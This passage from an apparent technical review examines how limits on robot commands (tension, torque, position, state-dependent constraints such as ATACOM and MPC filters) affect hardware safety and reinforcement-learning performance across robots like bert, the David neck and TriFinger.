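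Position commands were less risky on bert than they would be on a stiff robot, because a spring with a stiffness of 2.75 newton-metres per radian connects each motor to its joint. If the motor runs 30° ahead of a blocked joint, the spring transmits about 1.4 newton-metres. At the end of an 8 cm leg segment, this produces a force of 18 N, a little over half the robot's weight. Raffin compares bert with StarlETH, a larger, 23 kg walking robot whose springs are about 25 times stiffer. On StarlETH, the same 30° difference would produce about 37 newton-metres. The soft spring gives bert some of the protection that a torque limit would give another robot, at least until the spring or the joint reaches the end of its travel.

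Raffin's main concern was that bert would tip over. The motors are fast and the springs soft, so a fall could damage the printed body or the electronics. Limiting motor positions could hardly prevent this, because a robot that can lift its feet can also lose its balance. The researchers therefore fitted safety bars that stopped the robot from tipping over. They also programmed a simple recovery movement and used a treadmill to return the robot to its starting place, although a person still had to help after some falls.

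The slides for Raffin's thesis defence contain some evidence of later damage. A backup slide headed "Broken leg" follows slides about bert's second mission, for which the team had moved the robot's arm and added a magnet. Raffin gives no cause. The leg may have broken during learning, in a demonstration or in an unrelated accident, so the slide is not evidence for or against position commands. In the preface to the thesis, Raffin thanks the teams behind David and bert for helping him repair the robots. He doesn't list the repairs, but the thanks suggest that there were more than the chapters on experiments describe.

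The racing car learned to drive from camera images and its measured motor speed. Its policy commanded steering and throttle ten times a second, while a low-level controller regulated the motor current. Raffin restricted the steering angle, mainly to make the driving smoother. A car with limited steering can still hit a wall, and in some places the limit makes this more likely because the car cannot turn away sharply enough. A person therefore watched the car and ended each attempt before it crashed.

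Human supervision works for a short session. In five to ten minutes, the policy sends only 3,000 to 6,000 commands, and the person has to judge where the car is heading rather than check each command. The protection depends on the person's reaction time. If the car moves at 2 m/s and the person needs half a second to react, it travels another metre before the brakes go on. A supervisor cannot protect a tendon this way, because a dangerous tension can build up in milliseconds without changing how the cable looks.

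### Sensor faults that defeat a force limit

Raffin's pose estimator for David's neck, described earlier, can detect some of the sensor faults that matter for a force limit but not others.

Raffin fits 28 formulas, one for each way of leaving out two of the eight length readings. Seven of them leave out sensor 1, seven leave out sensor 2, and so on. If sensor 1 fails, the seven formulas that leave it out still give similar estimates of the head's pose. Every other group includes formulas that use the bad reading, so its estimates vary more. The program calculates the variance of each group's estimates, rejects any group whose variance is above a threshold and uses the one that remains. If more sensors fail, it moves on to formulas that leave out three, four or five readings. There are 210 formulas in total.

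After four failures, the estimate comes from formulas that each use only three sensors. Such formulas had mean errors of 0.9 mm and 1.2° on stationary poses, well within the margins that counted as success during the neck's training.

When Raffin simulated a slack tendon, the variance jumped immediately. He also simulated a frozen sensor, which keeps repeating its last value. This fault went unnoticed until the neck moved, because the old value was still correct until then. Real faults can be less obvious, and a sensor that drifts slowly might stay below the threshold for a long time.

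The estimator checks lengths, but the 40 N limit depends on force measurements. Suppose a force sensor freezes at 20 N while the policy commands 30 N. The controller keeps winding in cable, as it does when a sensor is stuck at zero. If the head is free to move, the neck bends and all eight length readings change together to match a real pose, so the estimator detects no fault while the tension rises.

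If someone is holding the head, the estimator may detect that one tendon is getting shorter while the other readings stay the same, but there is little time to act. With the stiffness of 50 N/mm used in earlier examples, a motor winding in the tendon at 10 mm/s needs only 3.6 mm, or about a third of a second, to raise the tension from 20 N to a breaking load of 200 N. The program also ignores a suspicious length reading and carries on, which helps it estimate the pose but does not protect the tendon. A designer who wants both would have to let the same alarm stop the motors.

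A more direct check would compare the force sensor's reading with an independent estimate of the tension. The motor current gives a rough one. On a springy neck, the pose also depends on the four tensions, so formulas like Raffin's could predict each tension from the pose and the other three. A large disagreement would indicate a faulty sensor or a person touching the head, and stopping would be reasonable in either case. Raffin doesn't report such a check. On a pneumatic arm, a regulator on the air supply can limit the pressure without any sensor. If it is set just above the policy's maximum, a faulty pressure reading cannot make a muscle pull much harder than the designer intended.

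### How far these reports support action limits

The table lists what each group reported. "Programmed" means that the commands came from a fixed or random programme, not from a learning policy.

| Robot | Commands and limit | Running time | Reported damage | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMY1 | Changes in muscle pressure, within 0 to 3 bar | About 28 hours of RL | None | Soft muscles, simulated balls |
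| PAMY2 | Changes in muscle pressure, range not stated | 25 days programmed; RL time not stated | No significant wear | Low-friction tendon tubes, simulated balls, penalty near joint limits |
| TriFinger, single fingers | Torque clipped to a maximum | 72 and 79 days programmed | One broken shell, one broken belt | Checks on speed, angle and timing |
| TriFinger, complete robot | Joint angles, with torque clipped underneath | 23 minutes of RL | None | The same checks, joints that give way, soft fingertips |
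| TriFingerPro | Limits on torque and joint position | One week programmed, on two robots | None | Sturdier parts |
| bert | Motor positions | Up to six hours of RL | None in training; a leg broke at an unknown time | Soft springs, safety bars, gSDE |
| Racing car | Throttle and limited steering | 5 to 10 minutes of RL | None | Human supervisor, gSDE |

Most entries in the damage column are "none", but a short run without a failure doesn't show that failures are rare. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, a robot that averages three failures in a given period still has a 5% chance of getting through that period without one. PAMY1's 28 hours are therefore compatible with a failure about every nine hours, and PAMY2's 25 days with one about every eight days. Wear makes failures more likely over time, so short runs are even less informative. Both TriFinger fingers that eventually broke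 would have passed a 25-day test without a fault.

Published reports are also a selective sample, because a group whose robot breaks in the first week is more likely to repair it and start again than to write a paper. Guist and colleagues mention that PAMY2 went through several versions before the long run, but don't describe how the earlier ones failed. Raffin's account of the damaged neck tendons is unusual, and he included it because the damage supported his case for smoother noise.

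Robots with limited actions also tend to have tough hardware, because designers who worry about damage usually work on both. PAMY2 has pressure commands, light moving parts and low-friction tubes. TriFinger has a torque limit and joints that yield when pushed. The game-playing robot that ran for weeks had carefully chosen bearings. None of these groups removed or widened the action limit to see what would break.

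Two of the robots would allow a fairer comparison. PAMY2's software accepts either target pressures or target joint positions, and TriFinger accepts either torques or joint angles. An experimenter could train the same robot on the same task with each kind of command, using equally smooth noise, and record tendon tension or motor current and any repairs. On TriFinger, the experimenter would have to raise the torque limit for the position runs, because otherwise both versions would have the same protection. TriFinger is also the cheaper robot to put at risk, with parts for a complete one costing about $5,000.

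## Experiments on what the limits cost in learning and performance

Limiting a policy's commands can change how fast it learns and can also prevent it from performing the best behaviour. Researchers have measured these effects by training policies on the same task with different action spaces. They have mostly trained in simulation, where runs are easy to repeat, and then tested the finished policies on a robot.

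### Why a smaller range is a trade-off

A smaller range leaves fewer commands to try. Halving the range of each tendon or motor leaves 1/16 of the possible combinations on a robot with four tendons, and 1/4,096 on a walking robot with twelve motors. The robot spends less time trying commands that wouldn't have worked, though learning doesn't speed up by the same factor, because a policy can generalize between similar commands.

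Raffin uses a racing car to illustrate the drawback. Restricting the steering makes the car easier to train but stops it from going faster in sharp turns. A car with 25 cm between its axles can follow a curve with a radius of 43 cm if its front wheels turn by 30°, but the radius must be at least 93 cm if they can turn by only 15°. More training can make up for slow learning but not for this limit on steering.

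Before learning starts, a designer can partly check whether the limits rule out the task by testing a conventional controller within them. If the controller succeeds, the task is possible, although the limits may still rule out the fastest way of doing it.

### Clipping and normalization

How the software applies a range also affects learning. In many algorithms, including PPO, the policy draws each command from a bell curve, which usually starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The software then clips any command outside the range to the nearest limit. The table shows the effect of three ranges at the start of training. The last column gives the continuity cost defined earlier, which is about 17 for uniformly random commands.

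| Limits | Share of commands clipped | Continuity cost |
|---|---|---|
| ±1,000 | Practically none | Almost 0 |
| ±1 | 32% | 26 |
| ±0.02 | 98% | 49 |

With limits of ±1,000, nearly all commands fall between −3 and 3, so the robot explores little of its range. With limits of ±0.02, almost every command is clipped to one of the limits, and half of all steps jump to the opposite limit. Clipping also impairs learning, because if the policy draws 0.5 on one step and 2.0 on another, the robot receives 0.02 both times, but the algorithm updates the policy as if the commands had differed. Raffin warns that this problem is also hard to debug.

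The remedy is normalization, the rescaling from a range of −1 to 1 that SAC already uses. For a tendon force between 10 N and 40 N, the conversion is

T = 25 + 15a

where a is the policy's output. The physical limits stay the same, but the noise now fits the range.

Even then, 16% of a new policy's commands would be exactly 40 N, and another 16% would be 10 N. With four tendons, at least one would be at 40 N on half of all steps. Starting with a standard deviation of 0.5 would reduce the clipped share from 32% to about 5%. SAC's squeezing function avoids clipping, but with a standard deviation of 1, 14% of commands still fall in the outermost tenth of the range.

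Raffin mentions that normalization also lets a designer change the physical limits during training without changing the scale of the policy's output.

### Policies that stay at a limit

A policy may still act at its limits after training. If the reward favours speed and doesn't penalise effort, the best command is often the largest one. For example, the quickest way to move a 1 kg mass by 10 cm and stop it is to push as hard as possible for half the distance and then pull as hard as possible for the rest. This takes 0.12 seconds with a 30 N limit and 0.16 seconds with a 15 N limit. PAMY1 learned a similar strategy, using abrupt pressure changes for its strokes.

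A tight limit makes a policy more likely to issue commands at the limit, because the command it would otherwise issue may lie beyond that limit. For example, a car with restricted steering will probably hold its wheels at the limit throughout a sharp bend.

Commanding changes instead of absolute values can also keep targets at a limit for long periods. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* notes that clipping the accumulated target can concentrate targets at the edges of the range. On David's neck, random changes of up to 5 N, added to the previous target, would leave each tendon at exactly 40 N on roughly 6% of steps. A policy that kept commanding more force would hold the tendon at that limit indefinitely.

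The designer therefore needs a limit that the robot can withstand for hours. A test with random commands can be misleading, because tension spread evenly between 10 N and 40 N produces less than half as much heat in the motor's windings as a constant 40 N. A better test would hold each tendon at its maximum tension until the motor temperature levels off, then alternate between the two limits for the length of a training session.

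### Position, velocity and torque commands on a robot arm

Commands that leave some of the work to a conventional controller did better in early comparisons. In *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (2019), policies that commanded torque directly had trouble even learning to hold the arm up against gravity, so the researchers added a controller to do this. Policies that used impedance commands, which apply the spring-and-damper formula to the hand instead of the joints, learned quickly and performed well across the simulated tasks.

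*Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* lets the policy choose the stiffness of this spring as well as the target. That gives the robot more freedom in contact, but a force limit has to allow for the stiffest setting, even if the policy usually chooses a softer one. With a maximum stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a target up to 10 mm away, the spring can pull with 10 N.

*On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* compared 13 action spaces for a Franka arm on two tasks, reaching for a point and pushing a box. The researchers trained five policies in simulation for each action space on each task, and tested the best three on the real arm. They also measured how often a policy exceeded the arm's limits on speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). The table gives the results for five of the action spaces.

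| Command | Reaching: real success | Reaching: steps with a violation | Pushing: real success | Pushing: steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 6% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Change added to measured position | 86% | 14% | 48% | 98% |
| Change added to previous target | 69% | 0% | 36% | 3% |
| Joint velocity | 100% | 0% | 90% | 66% |
| Joint torque | 64% | 22% | Not tested | 89% |

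The first and third rows give the closest comparison of learning and performance with and without a rate limit. Both action spaces use joint positions, but the third limits how far the target can move in one step. The limit almost eliminated violations and raised real-world success in reaching from 6% to 69%. In simulation, however, policies learned more slowly with this action space than with any other. One possible reason is that the policy's inputs did not include the previous target, which a rate-limited policy needs.

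Learning also became much worse when the researchers added a separate rate limiter to the simulation. They attribute this to the same kind of missing information. They therefore trained without the limiter and used it only on the real arm, together with a low-pass filter. The limiter and filter corrected the commands before they reached the motors, which helps to explain how the velocity policy could succeed in 90% of pushing attempts even though its commands broke a limit on 66% of steps.

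Torque commands had neither of these protections. Policies that used them learned the reaching task fastest, but the researchers never obtained a pushing policy that they considered safe to run. Even with extra penalties and more frequent commands, the policies remained too jerky or aggressive for a hand working close to a table. Limiting each torque evidently wasn't enough to protect the arm. The action spaces used the robot's specified torque limits, which are presumably high enough to allow a violent collision.

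Finding workable settings also took many trials. Before the final runs, the researchers trained more than 20,000 policies in simulation and tried more than 1,500 on the real arm, partly to find velocity limits that allowed safe transfer. A team that trains directly on hardware could not run a search this large.

The newer comparison by Azimi and colleagues, whose results on smoothness appeared earlier, used camera images. In simulation, the arm picked up a block in at least 98% of attempts with each of the four kinds of command. On the real arm, joint velocities and changes in joint position each succeeded in all 12 trials. Changes in hand position succeeded in only five, even after the researchers stopped the hand from moving too close to the robot's base, and hand velocities failed every time. The researchers suspect that converting hand movements into joint angles magnified small differences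 between the simulated and real arms.

The safest action space depended on whether the researchers measured jerk or collisions. In the picking task, joint velocity commands gave a median jerk of 16 m/s³, compared with 53 m/s³ for changes of joint position. In the pushing task, velocity commands moved the block about four times as far but caused a median of eight collisions per trial, while changes of joint position caused none. Smooth movement in free space therefore doesn't imply gentle contact. The position controller was softer because the researchers had reduced its stiffness to prevent vibration.

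The two kinds of command also had different limits on the real arm. Assuming the usual units, the velocity policy could command at most 0.20 radians per second when picking up the block. The position policy could move its target 0.06 radians ahead every 40 milliseconds, or 1.5 radians per second if the joint kept up. This gap may explain part of the difference in jerk, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because velocity commands were also smoother in simulation, where the two limits were much closer.

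### Why different robots suit different commands

Results differ for walking robots. According to Azimi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that torque commands outperformed position commands on a four-legged robot but needed more training data, and Kim and colleagues (2023) found much the same for two-legged robots in the transfer from simulation to reality.

Eßer (2025), in *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control*, looked for the reason by writing the common action spaces as versions of one formula:

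τ = c₁q + c₂v + c₃a + c₄h

where τ is the motor torque, q the joint angle, v its speed, a the policy's output and h the sum of its earlier outputs. A torque command uses only the third term. A position command with stiffness K and damping D has c₁ = −K, c₂ = −D and c₃ = K.

Eßer tried 100 settings of this formula, with three training runs for each, on simulations of the Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, and evoBOT, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. On the Go1, position commands with suitable stiffness and damping reached 96% of the best return, whereas pure torque commands reached at most 54%. On evoBOT, torque commands equalled the best return and position commands reached about 54% of it. Position commands act like a spring that pulls each joint towards a set angle, which helps a legged robot to stand but holds back a wheel that has to keep turning.

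The same tests varied the scale of the policy's output. On evoBOT, cutting the scale of the torque commands to a third made no noticeable difference to the return. On the Go1, the smallest scale gave the best result of the four torque settings. These results suggest that starting with smaller torques need not slow learning or reduce performance, although scaling isn't a hard limit.

Eßer then tested whether the type of command restricts what a policy can do or only what it learns. He took the best policy for each robot and trained new ones to imitate it with position, velocity or torque commands. All of the new policies came within about 3% of its return. The differences must have arisen during learning, and one cause appears to be the movements a robot makes before it has learned anything. Eßer trained a torque policy for the Go1 to copy the random movements of an untrained position policy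 before reinforcement learning, and its final performance came close to that of position commands. This helped only partly on evoBOT.

This is encouraging for designers who want force commands because they make it easier to limit tension. A better starting point for the policy may fix slow learning with force commands. But imitation would not make a necessary movement possible if a force limit ruled it out, and Eßer's imitation test did not impose such a limit.

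How often the policy may send commands can matter as much as their type. In separate simulations, evoBOT needed at least 100 commands a second to balance and did best at 200, so slowing the commands below 100 a second to reduce wear would make it fall over. The Go1 could also do well at lower rates.

Eßer also compared velocity and torque commands on the real evoBOT. Both balanced the robot and followed the requested speeds, but with torque commands it balanced more smoothly and used less energy. The velocity controller followed small commands poorly, so it kept overworking the motors when the robot should have been almost still.

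### A tendon-driven finger with position commands

Some tendon-driven robots use position commands instead of force commands. Yuryev and Hughes trained a policy for a finger in which one tendon bends two joints and springs straighten them. The policy commands an offset in radians, which the software adds to the motor's measured position. They chose position commands because small servo motors of this kind usually can't control torque accurately.

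They trained two policies in simulation, one with their learned model of the tendon force and one with a simple formula, and ran both on the real finger. The fingertip had to follow a series of target positions as the finger closed and opened. The typical error was 12 mm with the learned model and 24 mm with the simple formula. Most of the difference appeared when the finger opened, because the policy trained with the simple formula, which left out motor friction, let the tendon out too far.

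Although the finger uses position commands, they resemble force commands in one respect. The simple formula is

F = 4.2 × (requested position − measured position)

with the force in newtons and the positions in radians. The software forms the requested position by adding the offset to the measured one, so the measured position cancels and the force is just 4.2 times the offset. An offset limit of 2 radians would therefore limit the force to about 8.4 N at the moment of each command, at least in a motor without friction. Eßer's formula gives the same result for any joint whose position command starts from the measured position. With offsets added to the previous target, only the motor's own maximum would limit the force on a blocked finger.

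That maximum is 21 N for this motor. While collecting data for their model, Yuryev and Hughes ran the motor up to its full force with the finger closed, so the tendon had to withstand this pull anyway. Changing to force commands would add little protection against a tendon snapping on such a finger, but it could add more on a neck whose motors are strong enough to break its tendons.

### What the comparisons measured

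None of these comparisons recorded broken or worn parts. The table lists what each of the main ones measured instead.

| Study | Performance | Measurements related to safety |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* | Reward, success, accuracy | Violations of speed, acceleration and jerk limits |
| Azimi and colleagues | Reward, success, time, distance pushed | Collisions and jerk |
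| Eßer, comparison of action spaces | Reward, speed-tracking error | None |
| Yuryev and Hughes | Fingertip error | None in the policy test |

Violations and collisions are more closely related to damage than reward is, but they are still incomplete measures of it. A robot can break an acceleration limit many times without harm, because manufacturers leave a margin, or wear out a tendon without breaking any limit, as on David's neck. Yuryev and Hughes measured tendon tension for their model but didn't compare it between kinds of command. Designers can therefore use these studies to estimate how much a choice of action space might reduce performance, but not how many hours of tendon life it might add.

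### Limits that widen during training

A designer can also start with a narrow range and widen it as the robot improves. This approach has produced some of the fastest learning on real walking robots. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a four-legged robot with a narrow range of joint angles learned to walk within 20 minutes, without training in simulation. *Grow Your Limits* (Smith, Cao and Levine, 2023) reports that the robot's top speed stayed below 0.1 m/s. Small movements around a standing pose rarely tip the robot over, but they also keep its steps short.

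Smith and colleagues wanted to keep the fast early learning without the low speed. They trained a Go1 robot with a policy that set twelve target joint angles 20 times a second. A fall took up 5 to 10 seconds, or 100 to 200 commands, and did some physical damage. Large jumps in the targets were a risk even without a fall, because at the stiffness they used, moving a target by 0.5 radians adds 10 newton-metres of torque.

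They tried clipping or rescaling the commands to a narrow range, but neither worked well, so they let the policy use the joints' full range and subtracted a penalty from the estimated value of any command outside a smaller recommended range. The penalty was ten times the command's distance outside that range, summed over the joints. Unlike the reward penalties described earlier, this one depends only on the size of the command, so the policy can learn to avoid large commands without trying them first.

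The recommended range grows a little at every step. A second neural network learns to predict the robot's next sensor readings. If a prediction is badly wrong, perhaps because the robot has stepped onto a slippery surface, the software reduces the range by 10% and lets it grow again from there. For example, if the range is growing from 0.2 to 0.6, where 1 is the full range, and a prediction is badly wrong at 0.4, the range shrinks to 0.36 before growing again.

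After about 80 minutes of training on flat ground, the robot walked 1.4 times as fast as with the earlier, fixed range. Without further training, it walked on average about twice as fast as with the fixed range in harder conditions, such as on a slippery ramp, a foam mattress and thick grass. Some of the improvement may come from another part of the method, which periodically resets the neural networks so that they don't rely too much on early experience.

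Smith and colleagues also report fewer falls and lower torques than with unrestricted exploration, but they don't claim to guarantee safety. The policy can still exceed the recommended range if the expected reward is high enough, and the range shrinks only after something unexpected happens. That may be acceptable for a robot that can survive a fall, but in a tendon-driven robot a single excessive pull could snap a tendon.

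For a tendon, a designer could combine a recommended range with a fixed limit. The recommended maximum might grow from 20 N to 40 N during training, while the low-level controller rejects anything above 40 N from the start. This would reduce the load on the bearings early in training without weakening the guarantee. Good early results would not justify raising the fixed limit, because they don't measure how much tension the tendon can withstand.

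## Limits that change with the robot's state: proofs and tests

A limit can change with the robot's position and speed. Such a state-dependent limit can prevent harm that a tension limit does not, such as a joint hitting its end stop or an arm hitting a person. But it needs more information about the robot, and sometimes about the room, and any proof of safety depends on that information being correct.

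### Why a fixed limit has to suit the worst state

A fixed limit has to be safe in the state where the robot is most vulnerable. Suppose a joint is 0.1 rad (about 6°) from its end stop and can brake at 5 rad/s² at most. The fastest speed from which it can still stop in time is

v = √(2ad) = √(2 × 5 × 0.1) = 1 rad/s

where a is the braking rate and d the remaining distance. At 0.4 rad from the stop the joint could safely move at 2 rad/s, and at 0.025 rad only at 0.5 rad/s. A fixed speed limit of 0.5 rad/s would hold the joint to a quarter of its safe speed at 0.4 rad, yet a policy that kept commanding 0.5 rad/s would still drive it into the stop. The only fixed speed limit that rules out the impact is zero.

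A fixed torque limit also cannot require a particular command, such as braking. If the joint is 0.1 rad from the stop and moving toward it at 1 rad/s, it has to brake at full strength immediately. Almost any fixed limit would allow zero torque, which would let the joint hit the stop.

At 1.5 rad/s the joint hasn't hit the stop yet, but even with full braking it would do so at about 1.1 rad/s. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) calls this passing a "point of no return" and counts such states as unsafe. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) similarly distinguishes states that meet every constraint now from states where the current policy will continue to meet them. A state-dependent limit has to keep the robot from passing the point of no return, which requires predicting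 how the robot will move.

### How ATACOM reshapes the action space

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) builds this prediction into the action space. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) revised it and analysed its safety.

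The designer writes each constraint as a function k that is negative while the robot is safe, such as a joint's angle minus its maximum angle. The software adds a slack variable μ, equal to the remaining distance to the limit, so that k + μ = 0. The combinations of robot state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface. At each step the software computes the directions that lie along the surface, and the policy's command selects only among them. The slack changes more slowly as it shrinks, so it never reaches zero and the joint never reaches its limit.

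For a single joint under speed control, the 2024 version turns the policy's command u into the speed

v = u × α / √(1 + α²), with α = exp(βμ) − 1

where β sets how close to the limit the slowdown begins. With β = 10 per radian, a command of 1 rad/s produces practically the full speed at 0.5 rad from the limit, 0.86 rad/s at 0.1 rad and 0.10 rad/s at 0.01 rad. Two different commands still produce two different movements, which avoids the learning problem that clipping causes.

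The software also adds two corrections. When something other than the command, such as an approaching obstacle, brings the robot closer to a limit, the first correction cancels that drift. The second pulls the robot back if it has already crossed a limit.

Speed control assumes that the joint can change speed instantly. For commands that set acceleration or torque, Liu and colleagues' 2021 version limits the speed towards a boundary to d/K, where d is the remaining distance and K is a constant in seconds. With K = 0.1 s, the joint in the example may move at 1 rad/s when it is 0.1 rad from the boundary, which is the fastest speed from which it can stop in time. But staying within the limit as the distance shrinks takes a deceleration of v/K, or 10 rad/s², twice what the joint can manage. If the joint's top speed is 2 rad/s, K has to be at least 0.4 s. The limit is then safe, but it allows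 only 0.25 rad/s at 0.1 rad, a quarter of the speed from which the joint could still stop. Liu and colleagues (2024) describe designing constraints that respect the motors' limits as an open problem.

### What the proof assumes

ATACOM's proof applies to every policy, but it requires smooth constraint functions and an accurate model of how commands change the constrained quantities. The robot also must not be at the limit of more constraints at once than it has independent commands, and its motors must be strong enough to carry out at least one permitted command.

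If the model is slightly wrong, or something pushes the robot, the 2024 analysis still bounds the violation. In the simplest case, the bound is the size of the disturbance divided by the strength of the correction. A disturbance of 0.1 rad/s and a correction strength of 10 per second give a maximum violation of 0.01 rad. A designer can move the limit inwards by this amount to compensate.

The proof also assumes continuous control, but a computer sends commands at intervals. Liu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that these time steps cause constraint violations, so the correction can reduce the violations but not eliminate them. In the joint example, with 25 commands a second, braking may start 40 milliseconds late. A joint moving at 1 rad/s then has only 0.06 rad left and hits the stop at 0.63 rad/s. Allowing for the delay lowers the safe speed at 0.1 rad from the stop to 0.82 rad/s, or to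 0.995 rad/s with 1,000 commands a second.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation of a seven-joint KUKA arm playing air hockey. The policy sent 50 commands a second, while the correction ran at intervals of 1 to 20 milliseconds. Shorter intervals gave smaller violations. At 20 milliseconds, the correction dominated the policy's commands and the arm learned poorly. They used a perfect model of the arm, so the violations came from timing alone.

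### ATACOM with a wrong model and on a real arm

In their 2024 study, Liu and colleagues again simulated the air-hockey arm, with 21 constraints on its joint angles and on the positions of its hand, elbow and wrist. To test the effect of a wrong model, they gave ATACOM a maximum joint speed between 50% and 150% of the true one. Underestimates generally caused fewer violations but weaker shots. Overestimates caused more violations because ATACOM commanded speeds the arm could not reach. With the correct speed, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to the 50 Hz command rate and to errors in following commands.

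They then let a policy trained in simulation continue learning on the real arm. The policy had scored in 87% of simulated attempts but 12% of real ones. After 3,000 real attempts over about 24 hours, it scored in 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner that hit the puck harder. The largest violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero.

This is the strongest hardware evidence for a state-dependent limit among the studies discussed here, because a day of learning with fast movements close to a table is a demanding test. But the policy had already been trained on the game before it ran on the real arm, so the run skipped the random commands of early training. Liu and colleagues estimate that learning from scratch would have taken more than 100 hours. They also smoothed the commands with a low-pass filter, and they report no measurements of wear.

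Reshaping the commands also hinders learning, because the formula above slows movement away from a limit as much as movement towards it. With β = 10 and commands of up to 1 rad/s, a joint 0.01 rad from its limit needs about 0.22 seconds to back away to 0.1 rad, instead of 0.09 seconds at full speed. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this effect by ignoring any limit that a command would move the robot away from.

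In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 runs per condition, policies learned faster this way and usually ended up performing better. Violations stayed close to zero, though they rose somewhat early in training, when the robot moved more freely. Magliano and colleagues also trained policies without constraints, and on two of the tasks these finished policies performed better partly by breaking the limits. A reward for good performance would therefore have taught the robot to be unsafe, and more training would not have fixed this.

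### Learning only where other tasks are unaffected

An arm often has more joints than its task needs, so a policy can move the joints in some ways without disturbing the task. Suppose a three-joint arm that moves in a plane holds a cup upright as long as the sum of its joint angles stays constant. The policy commands three joint speeds, and the software subtracts their average from each. A command of 0.9, 0 and 0 rad/s becomes 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3 rad/s. The corrected speeds always add up to zero, so the cup stays upright whatever speeds the policy commands.

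The set of commands that leave a task unaffected is called the task's null space. The general formula is

v = J⁺w + (I − J⁺J)u

where v lists the joint speeds, w is the movement that the higher-priority task requires, and u is the policy's command. The matrix J converts joint speeds into movement in the task, J⁺ is its pseudoinverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square), and I is the identity matrix. The second term removes whatever part of u would disturb the task.

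Zou and colleagues used the same subtraction to protect the column of their tendon-driven robot. Here too, clipping the joint speeds after the subtraction can undo it and tip the cup. The guarantee also depends on an accurate J. If the arm bends under load, movements that should cancel no longer cancel exactly.

Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this idea together with their other constraints. In a simulated air-hockey task, ATACOM kept the mallet at the height of the table and let the policy learn only movements along the table. For comparison, they let another policy use all joint movements, while one controller held the mallet's height and others avoided collisions. ATACOM learned faster and violated the constraints by less.

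A policy on a tendon-driven joint could also learn in a null space, by raising the tension in two opposing tendons equally to stiffen the joint without moving it. The tendons would still need a fixed maximum tension.

Null-space control protects only the tasks that the designer lists. A seven-joint arm that has to hold its hand in a fixed position and orientation still has one degree of freedom, which the policy can use to swing the elbow. The elbow could then hit someone even though the cup stays upright.

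### Safe commands calculated in advance

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan several commands ahead, carries out the first, then plans again. Planning takes time, which is a problem when a robot needs a new command every few milliseconds. Schäfer and colleagues do the planning before training, using MPC to find which combinations of state and command leave the robot able to meet its constraints afterwards. During training, a filter replaces any command that is not permitted in the current state with one that is.

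Suppose the policy commands an acceleration 25 times a second and the joint is again 0.1 rad from its end stop. The set of permitted commands then contains the accelerations after which full braking from the next step onwards would still stop the joint in time.

| Speed towards the stop (rad/s) | Permitted acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | −5 to 5 |
| 0.7 | −5 to 3.3 |
| 0.8 | −5 to 0.5 |
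| 0.9 | −5 to −2.2 |
| 1.0 | −5 only |
| Above 1.0 | None |

If the policy requests an acceleration of 5 rad/s² at a speed of 0.9 rad/s, a filter that picks the nearest permitted value makes the joint brake at 2.2 rad/s². The table also accounts for the 40-millisecond steps, unlike ATACOM's continuous-time proof.

The guarantee depends on the model. If a load reduces the joint's maximum braking to 4 rad/s², the joint will hit the stop at 0.45 rad/s after starting from a speed of 1 rad/s that the table allows. A designer can calculate the table for the heaviest load, but the limits will then be stricter than necessary when the hand is empty.

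Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on a real laboratory rig with one joint and reported safe exploration and stable learning. Extending it to more joints is harder. A complete grid with 100 values each for position, speed and command has a million entries for one joint, but would have 10⁴² for a seven-joint arm. A designer would therefore need to describe the set more compactly or treat the joints separately.

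Other methods avoid the grid by checking commands while the robot runs. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, describes a predictive filter that lets a command through if it can find a safe backup movement to follow it, and otherwise changes the command as little as possible. This needs no stored set, but the computer has to solve a planning problem at every step. A third option is a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive in safe states. The filter allows only commands that keep h from falling faster than a limit, usually a set multiple of h. Checking this rule is quick, but someone has to find a suitable formula first.

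When no accurate model exists, the robot can learn one. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) calculate how wrong the learned model might be and plan for the whole range of possible errors. Their guarantee holds only with high probability, and they tested it on a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter that also steers the robot away from states where the learned model is uncertain. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a safety certificate for a learned filter, but only for linear systems, in which doubling a command doubles its effect. A robot with a rubbery column that stiffens as it bends, or a tendon that goes slack, is not linear.

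### Restricting a policy to the motions of a task

Shared Control Templates leave the policy with even fewer choices. DLR developed them for assistive robot arms, so that people who can give only a few simple inputs could do everyday tasks. A template divides a task into phases and specifies, for each phase, how the inputs move the robot's hand and which positions the hand must stay within. A policy can send the same inputs in place of the person.

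For pouring a drink, a designer might define one phase for approaching the glass and another for tilting the bottle. In the first, the policy chooses where to move and the template holds the bottle upright. In the second, the template keeps the neck of the bottle within, say, 3 cm of the glass, and the policy chooses only the tilt angle, which is one number instead of six coordinates of hand movement. Even random commands cannot tip the bottle before it reaches the glass, as long as the robot knows where the glass is and the controller follows the template.

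This makes learning faster and less messy, but the designer has to write a template for each kind of task, because a template for pouring doesn't help the robot open a drawer. The pouring template may also rule out a better way of pouring that the designer didn't think of. It specifies where the hand goes but not how hard it pushes, so the robot could still break a glass that is in an unexpected place. A force limit in the low-level controller would cover that case.

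### Shields and recovery policies

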